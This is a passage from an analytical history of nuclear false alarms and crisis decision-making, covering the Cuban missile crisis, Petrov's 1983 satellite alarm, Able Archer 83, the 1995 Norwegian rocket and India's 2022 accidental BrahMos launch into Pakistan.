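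A long alert can instead make crews less willing to believe an alarm. The air-defence forces stayed at DEFCON 3 until 27 November, well after the newspapers had reported that the danger was over. An observer at one radar station wrote that the alert "soon lost its meaning" because everyone could see that it no longer matched events. Crews were working twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week, and nobody explained why. The region's intelligence staff once asked NORAD why news agencies were getting information first. By late November, these crews might have been slower to believe a real alarm than crews at the start of the crisis, even though the official alert level was the same.

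### A submarine with no warning system

On 27 October, American ships that had been hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Its officers had no warning system to consult and had been unable to contact Moscow for days. In the usual version of the story, the captain concluded that war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, refused to agree.

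The witnesses described different moments of danger. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was still underwater. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the greatest danger came after it surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby. The captain could have taken this for an attack and dived before anyone worked out what the Americans were doing. It is also uncertain whether firing the torpedo required three officers to agree.

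In either version, the main evidence of war was explosions or gunfire and the silence from Moscow, and a real war could have produced both. The radar operators could at least ask whether another station had detected the missile or whether anything had landed, but the men on B-59 had no similar check until they surfaced and saw how the Americans behaved. Officers can wrongly believe they are under attack even when no machine has failed, and those without sensors may find the mistake harder to correct.

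### The October 1973 alert

The United States raised its alert level again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. On 24 October, after Egypt and Israel had resumed fighting despite a ceasefire, American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might send forces to protect the Egyptians. President Nixon, preoccupied with the Watergate scandal, was unavailable for a meeting, so Henry Kissinger and other officials ordered DEFCON 3. Phillips writes that they wanted to warn Moscow not to intervene and were not preparing for war.

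The next day, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan reportedly set off the base-wide alarm. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officer recognised the mistake and recalled them before any took off. No sensor had reported an attack, so there was no predicted time of impact. Phillips does not say how long the alarm lasted.

The story is plausible but has weaker support than the Duluth alarm. Phillips says he followed Sagan where sources differed, so his account is probably not independent confirmation. For 1962, Sagan's version can at least be compared with an official history, although the two disagree about the place.

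If it happened as Phillips describes, the Kincheloe incident is also poor evidence that a crisis makes officers more willing to believe an alarm. SAC crews started their engines in June 1980 without a nuclear crisis, and mechanics can accidentally set off a klaxon at any time. The alert mattered more for how the incident might have looked to the Soviets. Soviet intelligence would have noticed American forces moving to DEFCON 3, and B-52s taking off the next day could have seemed like the next step towards war. Officials had raised the alert to send Moscow a message, and an accident at one base could have changed how Soviet leaders interpreted it.

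### Accident-prone organisations or working safeguards?

Sagan used cases like these to compare two theories. High reliability theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of faults. According to Katzenstein, Sagan found strong evidence for both but preferred normal accident theory because organisations actively resisted learning from their mistakes.

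The more optimistic theory has fair support. Sagan himself called it good news that Moorestown could recognise a friendly missile without a second radar. By the next day, the Air Force had arranged notice of test launches. It also changed the klaxon system at Duluth. McMullen and colleagues called the dispersal bases' safety record excellent. They mentioned only one minor aircraft accident directly caused by the emergency operations, despite poor runways and daily movements of nuclear weapons.

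The military also took precautions against starting a war by accident. According to the American Historical Association, NORAD and its American component added more than 100 fighters to Florida's defences in about a week. The rules of engagement required the fighter pilots to try to divert an intruding Cuban or Soviet aircraft before attacking it.

Backups have a more mixed record. They were missing on the morning of 28 October, and that evening the backup radar produced a false alarm. In 1961 backup lines failed together because they shared a relay station. These cases contradict a simple version of the reliability argument, in which every added sensor or line makes the system safer. Backups can still help, since a working radar pointed at the same area would have been very valuable at 9 a.m. on 28 October.

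Sagan's point about learning is persuasive, although people close to the faults often learned quickly. Their lessons did not reach the official record. The Falling Leaves after-action report recommended setting up the same system in any future superpower crisis, without mentioning the report of a missile near Tampa.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the risk of accidental war had been small because both leaders were prudent and had "unchallenged final control". Sagan accepted that Kennedy may have been prudent but denied that he had such control. Several cases in Phillips support Sagan. American commanders in Europe raised the readiness of some bases although NATO's commander had not ordered an alert. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews rushing to prepare the first Minuteman missiles left the launch equipment and codes together in a silo, which made it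 physically possible for one operator to launch a missile.

But the false alarms did not test Bundy's claim about prudence, because there is no sign that Kennedy had to respond to any of them. Katzenstein writes that fear led both Kennedy and Khrushchev to treat accidental nuclear war as their common enemy. This supports the idea that a crisis can make leaders more careful, which Barrett and colleagues' model of launches in a crisis does not include. However, Kennedy and Khrushchev showed this caution over days of negotiation, and a leader with five minutes to judge an alarm might behave differently.

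Sagan's evidence is stronger on how a crisis produces new faults than on how close those faults came to causing a nuclear war. After each alarm, people would have had to make several more decisions before a war began, and nobody knows what they would have decided.

### Learning from disasters that did not happen

None of these cases ended in a nuclear explosion, but so few cases are weak evidence of how large the risk was. If each of five alarms had a 10% chance of leading to war, all five would still end harmlessly 59% of the time. If the chance were 1%, they would do so 95% of the time. Five harmless alarms would therefore be unsurprising at either level of risk.

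The number of alarms is also unknown. Sagan found some that the official reports had left out, and a former Thomasville operator, commenting anonymously on Kelly's article, remembered another false launch there. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the Air Force took more than 18 years to finish responding to a request for SAC's own history of the crisis. The released copy still has passages missing.

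Popular accounts can err by repeating the most dramatic version of an event. Phillips includes a claim by the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that the explosion of a Soviet spacecraft on 24 October 1962 led the United States to believe a massive missile attack had begun. The explosion is on record, but NORAD's command-post logs for those days were still secret when Phillips wrote, so the false alarm is possible but not established.

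Hindsight makes the cases harder to judge. Katzenstein, drawing on the psychologist James Blight, argues that people who know the crisis ended peacefully tend to forget how confused and frightened its participants were. They may also credit the leaders with understanding more than they did. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned only in 1992 that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba, not 10,000, and that they had tactical nuclear weapons. American invasion plans had relied on the wrong figures.

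On 26 October 1962 the Moorestown crew identified a test missile from its path while there was still time to act. This single case is evidence that trained people could overrule a frightening first impression. On 28 October nobody had shown the attack report to be false before the predicted impact. The safe outcome is therefore little evidence of how well officers would have judged the alarm if they had been required to act before then.

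## The Soviet false alarm and war scare of 1983

Both superpowers knew they were in a crisis in October 1962, but in 1983 most of the fear was on the Soviet side, and American officials argued for years about whether it had been real. The false alarm of 26 September 1983 was also harder to judge than those of November 1979 and June 1980. American officers had rejected the false data in the earlier cases because working sensors showed no attack, whereas in 1983 the false report came from a Soviet warning satellite itself.

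Much of the tension concerned missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed medium-range SS-20 missiles, and NATO planned to respond from late 1983 by deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. The fullest American account of Soviet fears is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review declassified in 2015. It estimated that new radars and satellites had just raised Soviet warning time against American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. The Soviets calculated that a Pershing II attack on Moscow would leave them only about eight minutes, less than the 10 to 15 in Thompson's account. They assumed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its official range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

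Military encounters added to the strain. In a collection of Soviet and American documents, the National Security Archive (2018) describes a huge American naval exercise in the Pacific that spring, in which Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over an island that the Soviet Union claimed. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, responded by ordering his forces to shoot down future intruders. On 1 September Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, an airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying nearby. According to a declassified US intelligence history that the Archive quotes, there was "no question" that Soviet ground controllers thought they were tracking another reconnaissance aircraft.

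The term "nuclear crisis" fits November 1983 better than September. The Soviet navy had been shortening the time its missile submarines needed to prepare for launch, but in September the Soviet Union and the United States were not confronting each other over a particular place, and accounts of the false alarm do not mention a special nuclear alert that night. In November, some Soviet nuclear forces did go on alert.

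### Operation RYaN

Soviet leaders had been looking for strategic warning of an attack since 1981. That February, soon after Ronald Reagan became president, the Politburo held a heated discussion of American policy in which, according to the Hoover Institution, KGB head Andropov and Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov raised the alarm. In March and May, Andropov told KGB officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

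RYaN was based on the reasonable idea that a country could not prepare for nuclear war without leaving traces. A February 1983 instruction to the KGB's London station listed 20 tasks, such as finding out where British leaders would shelter, how much blood was in blood banks and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. Moscow expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German files showing that the list had grown to 292 indicators by 1986.

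The reporting was the weak point, because KGB officers had to send in alarming information even if they did not believe it, and headquarters then became more alarmed and asked for more. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise-missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow singled out that report for praise. The cables usually gave neither sources nor context, so headquarters could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence.

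Stations also had to report every two weeks even when they had found nothing. This was sensible, because a long run of empty reports would have been evidence against an imminent attack. But the London station often failed to send the empty reports, while still sending alarming items.

Much of what is known about the London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain and later defected. He published the February 1983 instruction with a facsimile of only its first page. Documents from archives in Ukraine and East Germany have since supported his description of the programme, though not every story about it. Jones, who studied the East German files, thinks the full list of indicators makes RYaN look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter version did. RYaN's agents had, for instance, identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear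 war.

Officials inside the programme recognised that they could mislead themselves. At a meeting in August 1984, a senior KGB officer worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, wanted constant checks on whether developments really amounted to a crisis.

### The computer that scored the balance of power

The KGB also had a computer model, usually called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the Advisory Board, it came into use in 1979 and combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and the Politburo reportedly received its results once a month.

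The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

These scores measured relative strength, not the probability of attack. KGB analysts assumed that a much stronger United States might strike, and the computer could not test that assumption. Because the data included the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves, economic decline could presumably lower the score without any change in American plans. The weights reportedly reflected the factors that had mattered in the Second World War, and these may have had little to do with the causes of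 a nuclear attack.

The model could still have affected how likely Soviet leaders thought an attack was before any warning came. A CIA study on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's website describes a KGB estimate from early 1981, prepared with a computer program, that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Andropov announced the search for signs of attack that spring, which hints at a link. But he and his colleagues were also reacting to Reagan's speeches and rearmament, so the model may only have confirmed what they already feared.

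The Advisory Board thought a numerical model might appeal to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But it said the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear", and it found no military plans tied to the score. One passage suggests that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of its score falling below 40, but the government has blacked out the surrounding text, so readers cannot judge the source.

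It is also unclear how well the computers worked. Gordievsky said a similar model was in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. According to the East German files, the KGB was still planning to obtain reliable technology, and Wolf warned that Soviet computer projects might never become reality.

The model probably made an existing fear look like a measurement. If it influenced how anyone judged an alarm, it would mainly have influenced the leaders who saw the reports. There is no sign that the officers monitoring the satellites knew the model's score.

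### Why sunlight looked like missiles

The Soviet Oko warning satellites took turns watching the American missile fields. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened to one of them, Cosmos 1382, shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September.

Oko's designers had to distinguish a rocket's heat from sunlight reflected by the earth, so they had the satellites view the missile fields at a very shallow angle, across the edge of the planet. The line of sight then passed through a lot of air, which absorbed most of the reflected infrared light. A rocket would soon climb above the thickest air, where its exhaust would stand out.

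That night Cosmos 1382 was about 32,000 kilometres up, near the highest point of its orbit. The satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line. If there were high clouds over Malmstrom, two things would have gone wrong together:

- The clouds were above much of the air that should have absorbed the light.
- The sun was striking them at a shallow angle, so they acted like mirrors and sent a concentrated beam towards the satellite, when clouds normally scatter light in all directions.

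The viewing angle meant to suppress sunlight would then have made it much brighter. As different clouds reflected sunlight, the computer reported one launch, then four more.

Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that a Soviet commission also blamed reflected sunlight. According to RFE/RL, a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at the same moment.

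### What Petrov knew and what he reported

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre that night. The Sun Journal describes him as more of a scientist than a soldier and says he had worked on the first Soviet warning satellites. When the alarm sounded, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards him, and he ordered them back to their seats.

Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* summarises Petrov's interview with the Washington Post. He said everyone was in shock for 15 seconds, and that the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Less than five minutes after the alert began, he decided it was false, "largely on a guess".

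He later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles from a single base did not look like one. He also knew the satellite system had faults. Forden and colleagues write that the hardware had been rushed into service, and the Soviet Union had added it to its command system only that year. Finally, ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

The lack of radar confirmation could not have helped Petrov much when he made his decision. A missile from Montana would take about half an hour to arrive, and the radars could detect it only when it rose above their horizon, at most 15 minutes before impact. For the first 15 minutes, they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Newer over-the-horizon radars might have helped sooner, but Petrov's published accounts do not mention them. The ordinary radars' failure to detect anything became good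 evidence of a false alarm later, while everyone was waiting.

Petrov's doubts about the satellites were a weak reason to dismiss the alarm, because they would have applied equally to a true one. His best reason was the small number of missiles, but it depended on assumptions about American strategy. The following month, Ustinov told Warsaw Pact ministers that he feared a "decapitation strike", an attack intended to destroy the leadership before it could respond. He was talking about missiles in Europe, but such an attack might need only a few warheads, so an officer who shared his fear would have found five missiles less reassuring.

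Petrov sometimes attributed his decision to intuition rather than reasoning. He told the South China Morning Post that if he had used only his brain, he would have had to report a real strike, but his intuition was that the alarm was false.

Accounts also differ on what he did next. In that interview he says he reported that the attack was false. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", though they add that the General Staff was apparently calling him for more information. The accounts are compatible if Forden and colleagues mean that he did nothing to support the alarm. The alarm had already left his command centre, so he could not have hidden it by keeping silent.

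### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* gives the popular version of the false alarm, in which only an officer's doubt stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

Podvig thinks this misunderstands the Soviet system. The higher command centres still had to assess the alarm, and he is sure someone there would have recognised it as false. If nobody had, the leaders might have issued the preliminary command, but he believes they would still have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, and there would have been none.

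His argument about the chain of command is strong, because Petrov's superiors would also have had the radar data, which became more informative as the expected time of impact approached.

What the leaders would have done is less certain. The Advisory Board treated a launch on warning as possible and thought that, under extreme time pressure, the General Secretary alone might order it. But the Board was inferring Soviet procedure from outside. Vitalii Tsygichko, a former General Staff analyst, later said that the war plan called for "launch under attack" by all silo-based missiles. Podvig uses that term for a launch that waits for the first explosions, so Tsygichko's statement does not necessarily contradict Podvig.

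Andropov's kidneys failed in late September, and he often governed from hospital. His illness might also have delayed a mistaken launch, but it could have left frightened officials without clear direction.

Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise. The satellites' designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals, so Petrov had to tell his superiors that a system they valued was wrong. He did not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm. Podvig once took a more dramatic view of the incident, calling it "all but disastrous" in an article with Forden and Postol. His later assessment is better supported because it accounts for the steps between a satellite alarm and a launch. But he concedes that nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had called the attack real.

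The evidence for different parts of the story varies a great deal:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Soviet leaders told the KGB to look for signs of a nuclear attack | Texts of speeches and orders from Soviet and East German archives |
| The satellites produced a serious false alarm | Petrov's testimony, that of his superior General Yuri Votintsev, and a semi-official Russian history that puts it in July 1983 |
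| Sunlight on high clouds caused it | Reconstruction from the satellite's position, and reports of the commission's findings |
| The alarm reached the General Staff automatically | Petrov's testimony and Podvig's account of how the system worked |
| Petrov rejected it for the reasons he gave | His own interviews, about 15 years or more after the event |
| Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions | Podvig's interpretation of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories |

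Podvig thinks the July date may be a mistake, and he sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. But an honest witness can remember his reasons as clearer than they were, especially after many interviews about them.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of manoeuvres that by Soviet estimates involved 300,000 troops. The 1983 exercise added a new way of sending release orders and a simulated move from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

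Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. According to the Advisory Board, they took the following steps:

- They placed air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.
- They moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- They suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep more aircraft available for combat.
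- They kept some aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock and assigned them priority targets.
- They flew more than 36 intelligence missions.

Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who worked on SS-20 operations at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, remembered that his missiles also went on combat alert. He received updates on the exercise every six to eight hours. He believed Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, was in a protected command centre during its climax.

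On 8 or 9 November, the KGB told its stations in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, but no such alert had taken place. Gordievsky said the message implied that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. Intelligence officers had raised this false strategic alarm without any warning from a satellite or radar.

The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the Soviet Union was genuinely worried, but it found the depth of that worry hard to judge. Some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, yet American intelligence saw no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it would have expected before a war. The Board suggested that this mixed response reflected uncertainty in Moscow.

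The Board also criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984, which had stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A study later published by the CIA (1997) came closer to the Board's view, concluding that the war scare reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. However, The World points out that the Board had no original Soviet documents and interviewed no Soviet officials, and that the analysts who wrote the 1984 estimates reportedly stand by them.

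Later Soviet testimony supports part of each view. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military strategist, remembered frightening moments in 1983 but said the General Staff never felt that an attack was imminent, and he thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not recognise the name Able Archer and recalled no immediate threat, though he considered Autumn Forge dangerous and believed the United States might one day start a war. Yesin said he and his colleagues knew it was an exercise but could not entirely rule out a strike. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, was more alarmed and called the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period".

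Ustinov said publicly on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. He was campaigning against the Pershing deployments, so he had an obvious reason to sound alarmed. A February 1984 article in a confidential General Staff journal, which could hardly have been propaganda for foreigners, repeated his warning. But it opened by quoting him and attributed a similar judgement to Western observers, so it is not fully independent evidence.

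Some historians rank Able Archer close to the Cuban missile crisis, while others doubt that it was a crisis at all. The disagreement narrows if fear of a future war is separated from belief that an attack was about to begin. The secret speeches and military precautions are good evidence that the Soviets feared a future war. The evidence that they thought an attack was about to begin is weak, especially for the General Staff, which had to assess any alarm from the satellites.

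American officers may have helped by doing little. The commanders running Able Archer saw signs that Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert but did not raise their own readiness in response. The Advisory Board thought this was the right choice, though the commanders had made it by instinct and without proper guidance. A stronger response would have given Moscow more apparent evidence that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

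The war scare also qualifies Podvig's reassurance about launches. General Valentin Varennikov recalled that Zapad 83, a Soviet exercise in 1983, rehearsed striking first once there was reliable data that the enemy had decided to attack. Soviet leaders might therefore have considered striking first on strategic warning even if they would have refused to launch on a satellite alarm. If so, a mistaken conclusion from RYaN could have been more dangerous than a mistaken signal from Oko, because it would have come days before the expected attack, when leaders still thought they could pre-empt it. There is no evidence that they came close to striking first in November.

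A false alarm from Oko during Able Archer would have reached commanders who were already watching for an attack. The fault of 26 September was unlikely to recur then, because it depended on the sun's position near the autumn equinox. Other faults were possible, and Ogarkov and his staff would have had to judge any resulting alarm while nuclear weapons were already moving to combat units.

### Why the tension did not carry Petrov along

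Petrov's interviews do not show how likely he thought war was before the alarm. Fear of war was widespread in the Soviet Union that autumn, but he could have shared it without expecting an attack that night. His job was also to judge whether the satellite system was working, which may have kept his attention on the equipment rather than on American intentions, though he did not give this explanation in these accounts.

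Training probably helped most. Tension can make an attack seem more likely, but it does not make every alarm look like the expected attack. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, an alarm in a crisis had a 29% chance of being real. If a typical false alarm would show five missiles but only one real attack in a hundred would, that chance falls to about 0.4%, so even an officer who expected war could have rejected the alarm. Petrov did not do this calculation, but he reasoned similarly.

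His knowledge of the design gave him a reason to suspect a fault, though many Soviet operators who had not helped build their equipment distrusted it too. That knowledge may have mattered more because it gave him the confidence to reject the computer's warning in front of a room full of people.

Chance also played a large part. The clouds produced five apparent missiles. If they had produced several hundred, the rule Petrov used to dismiss the alarm would have led him to believe it. Until radar could confirm or rule out an attack, his only good reason for doubt would have been the system's known faults.

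The destruction of flight 007 less than four weeks earlier shows that tension could also mislead officers. The radars had detected a real aircraft in Soviet airspace, American reconnaissance aircraft operated in the area, and the spring's intrusions had made the air-defence forces determined not to let another pass. This evidence fitted what the controllers expected, whereas Petrov's alarm did not fit what he had learned about how a nuclear war would start. The two cases suggest that a crisis is most likely to mislead officers when a false or ambiguous signal resembles the threat they have been told to expect.

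Petrov is only one officer, and people know his name largely because he was right. If another officer had confirmed a false alarm and his superiors had quietly rejected it, the story might never have become public. The Soviet authorities also did little to encourage others to follow his example. Petrov said his commanders first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him over his paperwork. He believed the investigators wanted to blame him for the false alarm to avoid admitting that the satellites had flaws.

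## Real missile launches that had to be judged in minutes: Norway, India and Pakistan

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite reported missiles that did not exist. Sensors can also detect a real launch but leave officers unsure what was launched. Russian radar crews faced this problem in January 1995, when a research rocket took off from Norway, and Pakistani officers faced it in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile. Relations were fairly calm both times. In May 2025 India fired missiles of the same type at Pakistan during four days of fighting, so the 2022 and 2025 launches allow a rough comparison between calm and conflict.

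### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, its path resembled that of a Trident missile, which American submarines carry. Bruce Blair explained in a PBS Frontline interview that the Russian military always takes an unidentified launch from that area seriously because Trident submarines sometimes patrol there.

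Petrov had dismissed the 1983 alarm partly because five missiles seemed too few for an attack. A small number was less reassuring in 1995, because an American attack might begin with one missile exploding high in the atmosphere, where its electromagnetic pulse could blind Russian radars before the main strike. *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) quotes the journalist Mikhail Rodkin as saying that the Russian military was studying this possibility at the time.

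The scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, according to a history of the incident by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. The usual explanation is that the Russian bureaucracy lost the letter. Podvig, who reproduces the letter on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), suggests that someone may have registered it without noticing that this rocket would be much bigger than any of the more than 600 launched from Andøya before. Rodkin adds that the notice gave the place but not the exact time, because the launch depended on the weather. Better delivery would have prevented the alarm if the letter was lost, but if officers had it and misjudged the rocket's size, they would also have needed a clearer description of what they were about to see.

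It is unclear whether a person or a machine sent the alarm to Russia's leaders. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and a duty general who saw the report on a special terminal decided to alert the highest levels. But Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat quoted by Russia Matters, wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system all the way up to President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", which connects the president with his defence minister and senior commanders. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

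The rocket's path resolved the doubt. A ballistic rocket coasts once its last motor has burned out, so radar crews can then calculate where it will land from a few measurements. While the motors are burning, the predicted landing point keeps moving, which may be why the operators first reported an unknown destination. An officer at the warning station later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, so no extraordinary action was needed.

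Satellites probably helped too. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, they still provided 24-hour coverage of American land-based missiles, and Yeltsin could most likely see that no full-scale attack was under way. But that would not have ruled out a single missile from a submarine, so the radar track mattered more.

### How dangerous was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American writer on nuclear policy, believed that Yeltsin's senior officers had advised him to launch. Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger at 3 out of 10.

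Accounts of Russia's response to the Norwegian rocket disagree about basic facts. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. Podvig thinks the alarm probably went no higher than the command centre of the early-warning army, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. There were motives to exaggerate, since the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation and the services that ran the warning system were trying to keep the Strategic Missile Forces from taking it over. These motives do not prove that the scene was staged, and Sokov's account supports Yeltsin's.

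Podvig's stronger argument is that the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions, as he also thinks they would have in 1983, and that the system was not designed to launch anything in response to one missile. This holds whether or not Yeltsin opened the briefcase. Reports about the missile forces also conflict. The Washington Post's David Hoffman wrote that the whole strategic force went to a higher level of alert, while Sokov had heard that the alert never reached the launch crews. Even if Hoffman is right, a higher alert is several steps short of a launch, and Cirincione says only that he believes the advice to launch was given. Podvig's low rating therefore seems to fit the evidence better than Pry's description.

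Chatham House, the British research institute, describes the international security environment of the time as "amicable". Good relations may have made the president and his generals more patient, but nobody has documented how they weighed those relations. Despite the good relations, officers treated a research rocket as a possible attack. In a confrontation, the single-missile scenario would have seemed more plausible, though Norway might also have postponed the launch, as American officials postponed some missile tests during the Cuban crisis.

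### The accidental launch of March 2022

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* pieces together what happened on 9 March 2022 from official statements and local photographs. The missile was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's account of the track was as follows:

| Pakistan time | What the air force reported |
|---|---|
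| 18:43:43 | A fast object 104 km inside India, near Sirsa, heading south-west |
| Not given | After 70 to 80 km, a turn to the north-west |
| 18:46:45 | The object crosses into Pakistan |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan |

At first, Pakistani officers thought the missile was bound for an Indian firing range. After it turned, they had about five minutes to reassess. Unlike a ballistic rocket, a cruise missile flies under power and can turn at points programmed in advance, so its current heading may not show where it will end up.

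Indian officials said the missile was launched near Ambala, almost 175 km from Sirsa, and that Pakistan's map of its path was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala the more likely launch point because India has a known BrahMos base near there and none near Sirsa. At a BrahMos's usual speed, a straight flight between the two places would take about three and a half minutes. If India is right, Pakistan may have missed the first third of the flight.

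Pakistan's own figures are also hard to reconcile. A missile that covers 124 km in 3 minutes 44 seconds averages about 0.55 km a second, or less than Mach 2, but the air force gave its speed as between Mach 2.5 and Mach 3. The missile may have slowed down or taken an indirect path, or one of the measurements may be wrong. In any case, Pakistan was too confident when it publicly called its detection "perfect".

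### Why Pakistan held back

Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its military explained the next day that the measures for war or "times of escalation" differ from those for peacetime. The statement is unusually direct official evidence that the rules change in a crisis, although it concerned air defence and not nuclear retaliation.

Pakistan did take precautions. Indian press reports say its air force stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March. Pakistani officials broadly confirmed taking the necessary military steps.

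The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* gives several reasons why the accident did not become a crisis. A recent ceasefire was holding, and Pakistan was occupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. Pakistan's military also said publicly that the missile was "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain it, but it said this after the crash. While the missile was in the air, no radar could show what it carried. The missile also hit nobody, which made it easier to be patient.

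According to Pakistani officials, India did not use the military hotline to explain the launch, and its first public statement came two days later. Kimball (2022) reports in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that the statement blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance.

### What the Indian inquiry found

By August, the Indian Air Force was instead blaming three officers, who it said had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, and it dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). When one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, the air force told the court that the missile's "combat connectors" had remained joined to a junction box, according to *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan* (Negi, 2024). Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards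 Pakistan* adds that the inquiry had questioned 16 witnesses.

The connection was only part of the cause. Atia Ali Kazmi, writing for the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, quotes a finding that the crew knew about the connection but failed to stop the launcher's commander from committing an "unsafe act" that launched the missile. It remains unclear why the commander did this.

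Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version. In January 2022 India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, so a mistake by officers would hurt India less than a faulty missile. Sharma said the air force had blamed him unfairly. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that Pakistan rejected the findings and demanded a joint investigation. General Khalid Kidwai, who once ran the office that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said the launch "was no accident". The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* argues that India was testing how Pakistan would react.

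That theory rests mainly on the belief that so many safeguards could not have failed by chance. The evidence for an accident is stronger and includes a specific mechanism and named officers whom India punished. But Pakistani officers did not have this evidence on 9 March, and if the launch had happened during a confrontation, they might well have suspected a deliberate test.

### Four days in May 2025

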